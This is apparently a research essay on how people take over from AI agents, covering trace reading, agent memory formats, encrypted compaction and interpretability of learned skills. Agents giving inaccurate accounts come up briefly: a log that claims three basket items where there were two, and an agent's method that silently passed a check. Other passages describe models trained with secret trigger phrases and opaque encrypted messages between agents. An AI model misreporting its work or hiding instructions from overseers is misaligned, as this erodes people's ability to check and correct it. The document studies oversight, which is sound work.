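A person who supervised the agent may also struggle to take over its work. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) ran a related test with 54 computer science students, who each built a small web game. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The agent's users produced better games but did much worse on questions about their own code. When all the students then had to extend their games without the agent, its users did only slightly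 better than the others, and did worse after the researchers adjusted for their better starting code.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, found a milder version of the same effect. Their 35 participants looked for planted errors in code they had written themselves and in code they had produced with a chatbot earlier in the session. On average, they were 20% faster with their own code and found 11% more of the errors.

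Both experiments used short exercises. Professionals who supervise an agent for months may learn more about its work, but they may also pay less attention. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents on their own projects. Some followed along as the agent worked, while others turned to another task, and one said "I just watch YouTube." Some developers also kept files of project knowledge and past lessons for the agent's later use. Those files are probably a human successor's best starting point, because they are in plain language and somebody has already decided that their contents matter.

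### People who read an agent's trace

The raw trace helped every model in *Handoff Debt*, but people have had less success with traces. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company supervised an agent that carried out errands on the web and displayed each step with summaries and screenshots. The person and the agent together got the task wrong in 16 of 31 completed attempts. One participant believed what they read in the log, that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket, but the basket held two. Another said that after missing the moment to check, "it's hard for me to go back."

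The researchers then designed a display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Twelve new participants found errors faster with it, but their verdicts on the agent's answers were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people who had used the old display.

Other new displays did improve accuracy. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people answered questions about short stretches of coding agents' traces. They got 76% right in an average of 99.7 seconds with ordinary logs, and 95% in 44 seconds with a visual display. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a rise in accuracy from 80% to 93% among eight people who looked up facts in longer runs. The difference may lie in the questions asked. A better display helps people find something in the trace, such as which command failed. It does little to help them judge whether the agent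 was right, which often depends on something the agent never looked at.

A successor needs to do both, and also needs to know which approaches the agent tried and dropped. *Atlas* (2026) explains that a chronological log makes these hard to find, because abandoned approaches leave no mark on the finished product and the reader has to search for them among the intermediate entries. Some researchers in that study drew their own tables and graphs of what the agent had done.

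In practice, people rarely read everything. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews with 17 developers, who described using spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review. An example in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, shows how much there can be to read. A system of five agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to find which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. Passi and Singh add that the records people need are often scattered across plans, tool calls and memory, and that even with all of them a user often can't tell why an agent chose a tool or changed its approach.

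A biology laboratory that tests agents on routine analysis had one agent compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent's answer fell within the accepted range, and the scientists at first counted it as a success. When they reviewed its work, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to be close to average. A successor that inherited the results and a note that the check had passed would have had no reason to doubt the method, and might have used it on the next group of flies. The full trace is therefore worth keeping even where short notes are better for resuming work.

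### What a human version would measure

A human version of the experiment could start from the same interrupted repairs. Programmers new to the project would each randomly receive the files alone, the raw trace, summary notes or structured notes. The researchers would measure how long each person took, including reading time, to make a correct next move and to finish. They would also count promises kept, actions repeated and working repairs broken.

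Before touching the code, each person would write down what was finished, what was left to do and how sure they were. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results suggest that the new material might raise confidence more than accuracy, and finishing times alone wouldn't reveal that. Some of the notes should contain a false statement, to measure how often people check them. It would also help to include notes by human programmers, who leave bad notes too, so that the AI isn't blamed for a difficulty that comes with any takeover.

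The experiment would take a considerable but not prohibitive amount of programmers' time. Borg and colleagues calculate that 75 people were enough to detect only a fairly large effect. But one person can do several different repairs, each with a different kind of record, as Oertel and colleagues' participants did with their programming tasks, which provides more data per person. Forty interruption points with four kinds of record would make 160 sessions. At two hours each, that is 320 hours, or eight working weeks for one programmer.

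Software is a good place to start because the successor can run tests to check its work quickly and fairly reliably. A successor in hospital purchasing would have no similar way to discover that a supplier was still expecting a second order by Friday. A purchasing version of the experiment would need simulated suppliers that keep track of what the first agent promised them and complain if its successor doesn't follow through.

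One more group should have the raw trace and a second AI model to read it for them, since a programmer would probably do this in real life. The results in *Handoff Debt* are encouraging, because Gemma and Devstral both made good use of a trace that Qwen had left. People in this group would rely on the second model's account, and some would surely accept it without checking. But they could ask the model where in the trace a claim came from and read those few lines themselves, which is much less work than reading for an hour.

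## What a person finds on opening an AI agent's memory

The successors in those experiments each received a prepared record. After a sudden shutdown there may be no such record, and the obvious place to look is the agent's own memory. How much a person can read there depends mostly on how the designers chose to store its contents.

Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent learned in March not to pay supplier A until the supplier sends a credit note (a document that reduces what the hospital owes). The buyer who takes over might find that instruction in any of six forms.

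| Form | What the buyer would see |
|---|---|
| Plain text file | "Do not pay supplier A before the credit note." |
| Database record | Supplier: A. Payment status: on hold. Entered: 3 March. |
| Model-written summary | "Invoices are up to date, apart from a query with supplier A." |
| Embedding | 0.59, 0.41, 0.69 and perhaps a thousand more numbers |
| Latent memory (a model's saved internal states) | Several lists of thousands of numbers |
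| Model weights | Billions of numbers, none of them labelled "supplier A" |

Many agents store memory in more than one format, so a buyer who cannot interpret the embeddings may still find the same instruction in a text file.

### Files, records and summaries

An agent writes a text file much as a person would, and finds things in it by opening it or searching for a word. The buyer can read the file in any text editor, correct wrong lines and delete outdated ones. But the buyer may see more of the file than the agent did. Anthropic says that Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its automatic memory, whichever comes first, at the start of a session, so the agent may never have acted on an instruction on line 300.

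A database record splits information into named fields. Software retrieves it with a query such as "list every supplier on hold", which is more reliable than searching text for a phrase the agent may not have used every time. A person can correct a record by changing a field or delete it by removing the row. To read the records, the buyer needs a screen that displays them or a colleague who can write queries. The main weakness is that people chose the fields in advance. If nobody included a field for reasons, the buyer can see that supplier A is on hold but not why.

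A model writes a summary during compaction or at the end of a session, and the software later puts it into the context window. Summaries are pleasant to read, so their omissions are easy to miss. They are also hard to correct, because the agent may repeat the mistake when it writes the next summary from the same material. Ding and colleagues found that memory systems tend to delete an entry but keep any summary that already includes it. The buyer might delete the instruction about supplier A once the credit note arrives, and find a month later that the agent still refuses to pay.

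### Embeddings and the search for similar text

An embedding model turns a piece of text into a fixed-length list of numbers, which a vector database stores. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536 numbers (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026, *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*). To retrieve a memory, the agent's software embeds the current question and searches the database for the stored items whose numbers are most similar.

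The usual measure is cosine similarity. It treats each list as an arrow and compares the directions in which the two arrows point:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows, and dividing by it removes the effect of length. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

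In a toy example with only three numbers per note, "pay supplier A on the 14th" might become (0.61, 0.35, 0.71) and "do not pay supplier A before the credit note" might become (0.59, 0.41, 0.69). Their dot product is 0.61 × 0.59 + 0.35 × 0.41 + 0.71 × 0.69, or about 0.993. Dividing that by the product of their lengths, which are about 0.999 and 0.996, gives a cosine similarity of about 0.998. An unrelated note about gloves, stored as (0.20, 0.90, 0.38), would score only about 0.71 against the first instruction.

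The two instructions about supplier A conflict, but the score mostly reflects their shared topic. Real embeddings have far more numbers than this invented example and can separate such sentences better. An agent that looks up what to do about supplier A may still retrieve either instruction or both. If the database returns only the closest match, a score difference in the third decimal place could determine whether the hospital pays.

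The buyer can't tell from (0.59, 0.41, 0.69) whether the source text contains the word "not". Many stores keep the source text beside each embedding, so the buyer can read that and ignore the numbers. Deleting an entry then removes both. To correct an entry, the buyer has to edit the text and have the software compute a new embedding, or searches will still use the old one.

Researchers have become steadily better at recovering text from embeddings, which weakens the privacy protection some organisations expect from storing only the embeddings. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) describes early attacks that recovered words but not their order. In 2023 Morris and colleagues published vec2text, which recovers whole sentences. One model guesses the text from the embedding. The software embeds the guess, and a second model revises it based on the difference between the two embeddings.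 The software repeats these last two steps to refine the guess. In the best case, this recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly.

Elaasar and Lopes trained the same method on newer commercial embeddings and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. With OpenAI's embeddings, it recovered 24.5% of general instructions exactly, apart from capitalization, and 47.4% of instructions about health, perhaps because many of these begin with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". It recovered short pieces of code least often. The lower figures aren't evidence that newer embeddings are safer, because the researchers used different texts and allowed at most five rounds of revision.

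These results are alarming for privacy but only mildly useful to someone taking over work. Most of the inexact reconstructions of ordinary prose were close in meaning, which may be enough for a thief, but the buyer needs exact details, such as whether the payment is due on the 14th or the 4th. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often names and numbers survived. Training the two models for OpenAI's embeddings took about 61 hours on five powerful graphics cards. Recovery may still be possible after a provider withdraws its embedding model, since *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes a method that does not need to query the original.

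If the embedding model is still available, an easier method is for the buyer to guess a sentence, embed it and look for a match. Identical wording should score almost exactly 1, so this can confirm a suspicion about a particular sentence. But a score of 0.998 wouldn't confirm it, because the opposite instruction might score the same.

### Latent memory and weights

A language model computes a long list of numbers at each token it reads, and each list reflects the text before it. Latent memory stores some of these lists, which are the model's internal states, so that the model can reuse them without rereading the text.

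*ElasticMem* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. A fixed copy of a language model reads each piece of text once. The software saves the last internal state as a search key and a number of the final states as a cache. When a question comes in, the software compares the working model's internal state with the keys, again by cosine similarity. A small additional network then sets how many cached states to use from each of the best matches. The number can be zero if a piece of text looks relevant but doesn't help. The software converts the selected states into a suitable form and inserts them into the working model's input in place of words.

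Nobody can read the cache, but the software stores the original text with each key and cache. The buyer could therefore read the sentence about supplier A, delete the text, key and cache together, or rewrite the text and run it through the model again. Nobody can see what the model took from the text. The designers could log that the supplier A note contributed eight states, but not whether those states conveyed the word "before".

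Training can also put facts into a model's weights, where no row or file corresponds to supplier A. The only simple way for the buyer to retrieve such a fact is to ask the model, but the buyer may be unable to tell a stored fact from a plausible guess. Correcting the fact takes further training, which can disturb other knowledge in the weights, and the usual way to check the correction is to ask again. Researchers have had some success in extracting skills from weights, notably from a chess program, but such research is hardly practical for a hospital that needs to find out why it hasn't paid an invoice.

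### OpenAI's encrypted compaction

Embeddings and latent states are inherently hard to read, whereas OpenAI makes compacted conversations hard to read by encrypting them.

The customer's software can request compaction by sending the full context window, including messages, tool descriptions and tool results, as long as it still fits within the model's limit. The developer can instead set a threshold, 200,000 tokens in OpenAI's example, and the server compacts the conversation automatically when it passes that length.

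The customer gets back a shorter window that includes an encrypted item. Some earlier items may also remain as ordinary text, as the user's message does in OpenAI's sample. According to OpenAI's guide, the encrypted item carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" and is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The software sends it back with the next message, and the model continues from there.

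The hospital's buyer might open the agent's current context and find the original instruction to keep the wards supplied, followed by a long string of random-looking characters. The promises to suppliers would be somewhere in that string.

OpenAI's descriptions leave some doubt about what the item contains. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a post about the company's coding agent, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) wrote that the item preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation, which sounds like saved internal states. The current guide describes the model as producing a "summary", which sounds like text. OpenAI could make text legible immediately by giving customers an unencrypted copy, but an unencrypted copy of internal states would be another list of numbers.

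The stated benefit of compaction is a better balance of quality, cost and delay in long conversations, which is credible because the model has less to read at each turn. Compaction also has a privacy benefit, which may matter a great deal to a hospital. It works with zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI does not keep a customer's data. The customer holds the encrypted item between turns and sends it back each time, so OpenAI doesn't have to store the conversation.

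This explains why the customer holds the item but not why it is encrypted, since a plain-text summary could be passed back and forth in the same way. The more likely reason is that the item contains the model's reasoning. OpenAI does not show customers that reasoning in full, probably in part because competitors could train their own models on it.

### What the customer can still keep

Before compaction, a customer can save a readable copy of everything that passes through its own software. That covers the messages, the agent's visible answers, the actions it took with tools, and the results of those actions. For the hospital, this would include every chat with a supplier.

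Developers can easily lose this material by accident. To reduce delays, OpenAI suggests dropping everything before the latest compaction item when sending the next request. This is reasonable for requests, but a developer who does the same to the only stored copy will delete the readable history and keep the unreadable replacement. Archiving the conversation first prevents this. Ideally, the agent would also write a short handover note at that point, since a 200,000-token transcript takes about ten hours to read. The note might not match what the encrypted item contains, so someone should occasionally check it against the transcript.

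If the agent uses an outside tool server, automatic compaction keeps the server's label but not its address or credentials, so the customer's software has to supply those again. The buyer can't recover a login from the encrypted item, but doesn't need to, because the hospital must already have it.

A readable part of the record can also become unreadable. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can split a job among several subagents. In early June 2026 it began to encrypt the instructions that the main agent passes to them, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reported, so the session history shows an unreadable string in place of the task description. A developer who saved that history could still see what a subagent did, but not what the main agent had told it to do. A successor needs those instructions because they include the purpose of unfinished work.

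### Compaction that people can read

Codex can continue its work from readable text. When a developer runs it with another company's model, it prompts that model for a short handoff summary and stores the answer as plain text, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (2026). Vaughan warns that the quality depends on how well the model follows instructions. OpenAI's unreadable compaction is therefore evidently a choice, though it may well be better for the model.

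Anthropic instead has Claude write a summary on the company's server, and the customer can keep the most recent turns word for word, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*. AWS's *Compaction*, the equivalent guide for customers who use Claude through Amazon, includes sample code that prints the summary. The customer can also write the instructions for the summary. A hospital could ask for every promise to a supplier with its date, and every blocked supplier with the reason and the name of the person who can lift the block. These instructions replace Anthropic's defaults entirely, so hastily written ones might lose something the defaults would have kept.

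Readable compaction still discards the original wording. According to Anthropic's *Compaction*, the automatic version drops all the messages before the summary, so a customer needs an archive here as well. Anthropic also offers the file-based memory described earlier. The agent can update it while working, and a person can read it without waiting for the context window to fill up.

The two methods can work together. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's program for testing AI models, can warn a model to save important material to its memory before compaction. By default, it gives this warning when it has a model write a summary, but not when it uses a provider's own compaction service. This is sensible if only the same model will continue the work, since it can presumably continue from whatever the provider returns. But the default is backwards if a person takes over from an OpenAI model,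 because they need readable notes most when the compacted record is encrypted.

A common standard might help, though perhaps only partly. *Session Compaction*, a July 2026 draft by the developer benbrandt for a protocol that connects agents to programs such as code editors, proposes an optional summary for users to read. Agents that have only an encrypted result would omit it. The summary would exclude hidden instructions and need not contain everything the model continues from. It could help a buyer understand the agent's state, but the model may be working from something longer.

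### Where an entry came from

Even if the buyer finds a plain sentence, such as "Hold payments to supplier A," they still have to decide whether to obey it. It might come from the finance director, from supplier A's competitor, or from the agent's misreading of an email.

Most memory systems explicitly represent only the content of each entry, not its provenance, meaning where it came from and how it has changed since. Ding and colleagues propose adding seven fields to each entry in an agent's memory: what authorised it, who may use it and for what, whether it can change, its provenance, which decisions it affected, whether it is evidence or a commitment, and when it dates from.

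An entry with these fields might read: "Hold payments to supplier A. Source: email from accounts, 3 March. Shortened by the agent, 9 April. Used to delay invoices 118 and 131." The buyer can then phone accounts to check the hold. If it was a mistake, invoices 118 and 131 need attention.

Unless each entry in an agent's memory is linked to its source and to the decisions the agent based on it, an audit can establish only what the memory contains now. Software has to record the source when the agent writes the entry, and the link to a decision when the agent acts on it, because nobody can reliably reconstruct either one later. Summaries make sources even harder to trace. If the agent condenses three emails into one sentence, a reader can't tell from that sentence which email said what, even if all three are still in the archive.

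Researchers have paid relatively little attention to overseeing how agents use memory and recovering from bad entries. Of the 435 works in the survey by Ding and colleagues, 269 deal with retrieving information from memory and 200 with writing it, but only 88 touch on auditing how an agent used it. Forgetting is covered in 66, and rollback, which means reversing the decisions that a bad entry caused, in 27. The survey does not cover every paper, but it included extra searches for work on oversight and recovery, so if anything its figures overstate the share of such work.

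Recording provenance takes effort, and a complete, unalterable history of every entry also preserves information that someone may have a right to have deleted. A hospital, for example, would need to decide how long to keep a supplier's private phone number in the history of an order.

### The case for latent memory, and the case for MOSS

The argument for using latent memory instead of readable text is that it may work better for the agent. Text either crowds the context window or loses detail when summarized, and internal states may retain more of that detail in less space.

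Feng and colleagues offer some support for this. They tested *ElasticMem* with two small models on questions about long conversations and on simulated household tasks. Its accuracy on the questions was 26.2% higher than the best rival's with one model and 24.6% higher with the other. These gains are relative, so if a rival answered 40 of 100 questions correctly, *ElasticMem* would answer about 50. Success in the household tasks rose by 66.3% and 27.2%, and *ElasticMem* used fewer tokens on them, on average, than any rival. The researchers did not measure time or computing effort, so the study doesn't show that *ElasticMem* is faster, though that is a reasonable hope.

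*Memory-Orchestrated Semantic System (MOSS)* (Lacasse, Hatier and Baker, 2026) describes a system that takes nearly the opposite approach. It keeps every conversation as dated plain text. A database on top of this archive divides the conversations into segments, each with a summary, the people mentioned, the main concepts and the mood. The agent turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and the database runs it without a language model. The system logs every call.

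The same query on the same data therefore always gives the same result. If the purchasing agent had used MOSS, the buyer could find the query the agent ran before it withheld a payment, run it again and see the same entries. An embedding search can be repeatable too, but the only explanation for its results is that some numbers were close to others. MOSS's designers acknowledge that it does not make the whole agent predictable, because the model may write a different query next time.

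The evidence for MOSS is thinner than the evidence for *ElasticMem*. It comes from one deployment, in which a single scholar has used the system daily since May 2025. By June 2026 the database held 110,183 conversation segments and a catalogue of 163,494 files. Lacasse and colleagues have not yet tested MOSS on any benchmark or compared it with another memory system. The current design has also been in use for only part of that period, because the structured database was added in the autumn of 2025 and earlier versions had no SQL. The deployment does show that the archive can survive a change of model, since the scholar moved between three companies' models and kept the same records.

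Relying on MOSS's database summaries calls for more caution than its designers show, because a language model wrote them. They report that the agent can answer most everyday questions from the database without opening the original text, which saves tokens. But if a summary turned "do not pay before the credit note" into "payment pending", the query would return the same mistake every time. A person can use the log to find the original entry and check it, but they have to suspect a problem first.

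Lacasse and colleagues are more critical of memory that a provider builds in the background. Their example is OpenAI's Dreaming, a June 2026 feature that continually updates a profile of the user from past conversations. They object that the user can't inspect the process or take the profile elsewhere, but concede that it needs no setup, and that most people will choose it for that reason.

Nobody seems to have compared latent memory and a design like MOSS on the same tasks, so it is hard to say how much performance an organisation would give up for readability. It may not have to give up much, because *ElasticMem* already keeps the source text, and text takes little storage. The whole MOSS conversation archive, about 44 million tokens, would take up about 180 megabytes. The hospital could let its agent work from latent memory and keep a dated plain-text archive for people. The agent might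 still act on something in its internal states that the text does not make obvious, and the only practical test for this is to have a buyer work from the archive for a day with the agent switched off.

### What the memory no longer contains

A list of everything in an agent's memory can look complete even when most of the agent's notes are gone. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) report this problem in *Where the Evidence Lives*. They built Lita, an AI companion chatbot that starts conversations as well as replying, and nine colleagues used it for about a month. Users could ask for a list of what Lita remembered and had inferred about them.

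One part of Lita's memory held notes on each user's habits and interests, up to three in each of four categories. If a new note matched an existing one, the software was meant to raise the old note's confidence instead of storing a duplicate. When a category was full, it was meant to drop the note with the lowest confidence. It looked for matches by splitting each note into words at the spaces and checking whether two notes had at least three words in common. But the notes were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so the software treated each note as a single word and never found a match.

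Every note therefore kept its starting confidence of 0.3, and the software dropped the oldest ones. It discarded 296 of the 402 notes (73.6%). It kept 12 of 61 notes for the person who talked to Lita most and 10 of 15 for the person who talked to her least.

A user who asked for the list would have seen up to a dozen sensible sentences and no sign of a fault. On average, participants rated Lita's understanding of their interests at the middle of the scale. Ikeda and Ishikawa summarize the problem as "contents are not dynamics." They missed the fault themselves in April, when they checked a description of Lita's character against another part of its memory that had the same fault. They found it only about four months later, when they examined the logs and the program.

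The broken comparison was not the only cause of the losses. Sixty-one notes will not fit into 12 places unless most are duplicates, so even a working version might have discarded many. But the fault certainly stopped the software from favouring notes that later conversations had confirmed. This was also one small study of a system the researchers had built, and a commercial product might have caught the error sooner.

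It isn't obvious what a working version should have kept, either. Two members of the research team looked separately at pairs of notes from the part of Lita's memory that described its character, and judged whether one note made the other redundant. They agreed on 58 of 100 pairs, about what chance would produce. If people can't agree on which notes are safe to drop, an organisation has good reason to archive old notes instead of deleting them.

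A purchasing agent with a similar limit for each supplier would lose the most notes about the suppliers it dealt with most, and it had probably made the most promises to those suppliers. Ikeda and Ishikawa recommend that such systems routinely report how many notes they write, merge and keep. If the hospital's buyer saw "61 written, 12 kept" at the top of a supplier's page, they would know to phone the supplier before relying on the list.

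## Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

A hospital can archive every message its AI purchasing agent sends, but much of the agent's skill is in its weights, where a human buyer can't read it. One of the few attempts to teach people a skill held in a network's weights was in chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that its network had learned to represent many ideas that human players use. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that human players don't use and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

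### Finding a concept

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. The search produces one preferred line of play and many rejected ones. For each position in a line, the network computes an internal state, again a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues define a concept as another list of numbers, v, that separates the preferred line from a rejected one:

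minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the internal state t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the state at the same point in the rejected line. The dot is the dot product, as in the comparison of embeddings. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the numbers in v, ignoring minus signs. Keeping this sum small leaves most of the numbers at zero, so the concept depends on only a few features of the state.

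If a state had three numbers instead of thousands, the preferred line might lead to (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and the rejected line to (0.6, 0.3, 0.4). The list v = (0, 1, 0) gives the first state a score of 0.9 and the second 0.3, so the purpose of the preferred line may be to increase whatever the middle number represents. The formula also allows v to be all zeros, so a working version has to require some minimum gap between the scores. v is a direction, and a position scores higher the further its state lies along it. If a plan is meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

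One pair of lines fits many directions, most of them meaningless. The researchers narrowed the choice by adding rejected lines that branch off at later moves. They also focused on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Ideas that settle such disagreements are likely to be ones AlphaZero learned late and people find difficult.

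The next test, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, was whether another player could learn the concept. This player was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version less than a fifth of the time. The researchers trained it on positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on others it had not seen. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it much less.

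The researchers then tested the remaining concepts for novelty. They ran AlphaZero's own games and grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main directions in which its internal states varied for each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reproduced it more accurately than the grandmasters' did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

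To find examples of a surviving concept, the researchers searched for positions where the same concept vector v separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one at every step. In one example, White's queen and rooks point at Black's exposed king, and most players would attack at once. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and regroups on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

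### Four world champions

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept as a baseline, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the player found AlphaZero's move. The puzzles were split randomly between the rounds before and after the teaching, and the players weren't told which puzzles shared a concept.

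| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51, or from 25% to 47%. (Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as 6 points, apparently because they divided by 16 both times.)

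Schut and colleagues describe no control group and compare each player only with that player's own baseline. The players may have learned something more general, such as that the answer in this study was usually a quiet, odd-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that world champions look for such moves anyway. They could have checked by repeating the comparison they had made with the early version of AlphaZero, showing some players AlphaZero's continuations for random positions. But four players are very few to split into groups, and there aren't many world champions to recruit.

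Of the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Any set of whole-puzzle gains that fits these counts and this average has a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement may well be real, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

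The players learned entirely from examples, because the method produces no written description of a concept. The researchers tried to describe one concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses while improving the placement of one's own pieces, but that could describe a great deal of good chess. They concede that it is not obvious what two of the concept's examples have in common. Human vocabulary may be least useful for the skills that make a program strong. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level, and identified human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

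### What chess offered that purchasing does not

The rules of chess don't change, so a lesson from last year's games still applies. AlphaZero could supply as many examples as the researchers wanted, each with the alternatives it had rejected. It played well enough that its choices could be used as the correct answers, even when teaching world champions. The grandmasters knew enough chess to learn from a handful of positions without any explanation. The researchers also had access to the network and could read its internal states.

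If a hospital still employed experienced buyers, they could learn from its AI purchasing agent by studying thousands of its past orders. But suppliers and prices change, and the results of a decision arrive weeks later and depend a lot on luck. For example, a cheap order from an unreliable supplier looks like good judgement until the supplier fails.

In benefits work, the law provides a firmer standard and appeals catch some mistakes, so agreement with the AI is the wrong measure of success. If the system wrongly refused claimants who are paid in cash, a caseworker who learned to match its decisions would score well and wrongly refuse them too.

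The hospital would probably not have the internal states either, because providers of commercial models normally don't release their models' weights. It might do better to study the agent's decisions. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. "Macbeth" always chose between condos, and "Thor" between refrigerators. Each character gave randomly chosen weights to five attributes, such as ceiling height, but the training examples showed only the resulting choices. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

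The models' answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights inferred from their choices, so they accounted for little more than a quarter of the variation. Training on examples of accurate answers raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. The models can evidently describe some of what they have learned, but a buyer who relied on their answers would often misjudge which factors drove their choices.

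To check those answers, the researchers estimated the real weights from 50 choices per character, using logistic regression, a standard statistical method. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that anyone who can observe enough of a model's choices can do the same. This is probably the more useful finding for the hospital. It could estimate how its agent traded price against delivery time without seeing the weights or trusting the agent's account, even after the agent was gone. But it would need a record of the offers the agent turned down, which an ordering system that keeps only the winning quote would not have. The regression would also miss any consideration that nobody recorded.

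### Putting internal states into words

Other researchers have tried to translate a language model's internal states directly into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy writes a description of an internal state, and the second tries to rebuild the state from that description alone. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that let the second rebuild the state accurately, on the theory that such descriptions must contain much of the state's information.

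They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (error when rebuilding from the description) / (error when always guessing the average state)

Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, which means that rebuilding from the descriptions gave 20 to 40% as much error as always guessing the average.

The descriptions have already helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They mentioned Russian long before the model had written any, which suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

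But the descriptions also contain many false details, and further training did not make these less common. For a text about Korean historical records, one description referred to a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often, so the researchers advise reading the descriptions for themes and checking everything else. A description of the purchasing agent's state might therefore be useful for suggesting "doubts about this supplier's reliability", but it would not be enough to establish that a payment is due on the 14th.

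It is also unclear how much such descriptions reveal beyond the text the model has just read. In one test, a grader had to classify the text from the description, and accuracy rose only from 83% to 86% during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that a language model given the original text would do well on all their tests. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) made this comparison for earlier methods and found that a model given only the text matched or beat them. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers have also found that the models writing the descriptions often report their own knowledge instead of that of the model under study.

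Describing every state also becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, because each description runs to about 500 tokens. A year of purchasing would produce a far longer transcript.

The work above concerns states that a model computes while it runs. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied the weights themselves. They trained an adapter, a small add-on that makes a model describe what additional training has changed in it. They tested it on 100 models, each with a hidden favourite topic that came up only after a secret trigger phrase. On a five-point scale, the adapter's answers scored 4.76, while guesses based on each model's replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38.

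A second adapter could recover the headline behind 100 news stories that a model had been trained on. But an adapter trained for one of these tasks was "essentially useless" for the other, and each had to be trained on thousands of specially made models. Even a perfect adapter would not help much with open orders, because it would return the equivalent of the headline, and the buyer needs the equivalent of the 100 stories.

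### Teaching skills early and writing facts down

These methods are much better suited to general skill than to facts about current cases, because general skill changes slowly. What the agent has learned about spotting a supplier in financial trouble will probably still be true next year, so the hospital can teach it to buyers while the agent is running and the suppliers are available to correct mistakes. Some error is also tolerable, since a player who goes from finding a quarter of AlphaZero's moves to finding nearly half has learned a lot.

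A buyer who recovered half of the agent's delivery dates correctly would be in serious trouble, especially without knowing which half. Case facts also go out of date quickly. A supplier's offer that expires on Friday is useless to someone who decodes it a month later. Writing these facts down as they arise takes little effort, so there is no good reason to keep the only copy in the weights, even for the experimental agents that store experience there. The same goes for small pieces of local know-how, such as which web form fails on orders above fifty lines. An agent may learn this through practice, as it would a skill, but it can still record it in one sentence.

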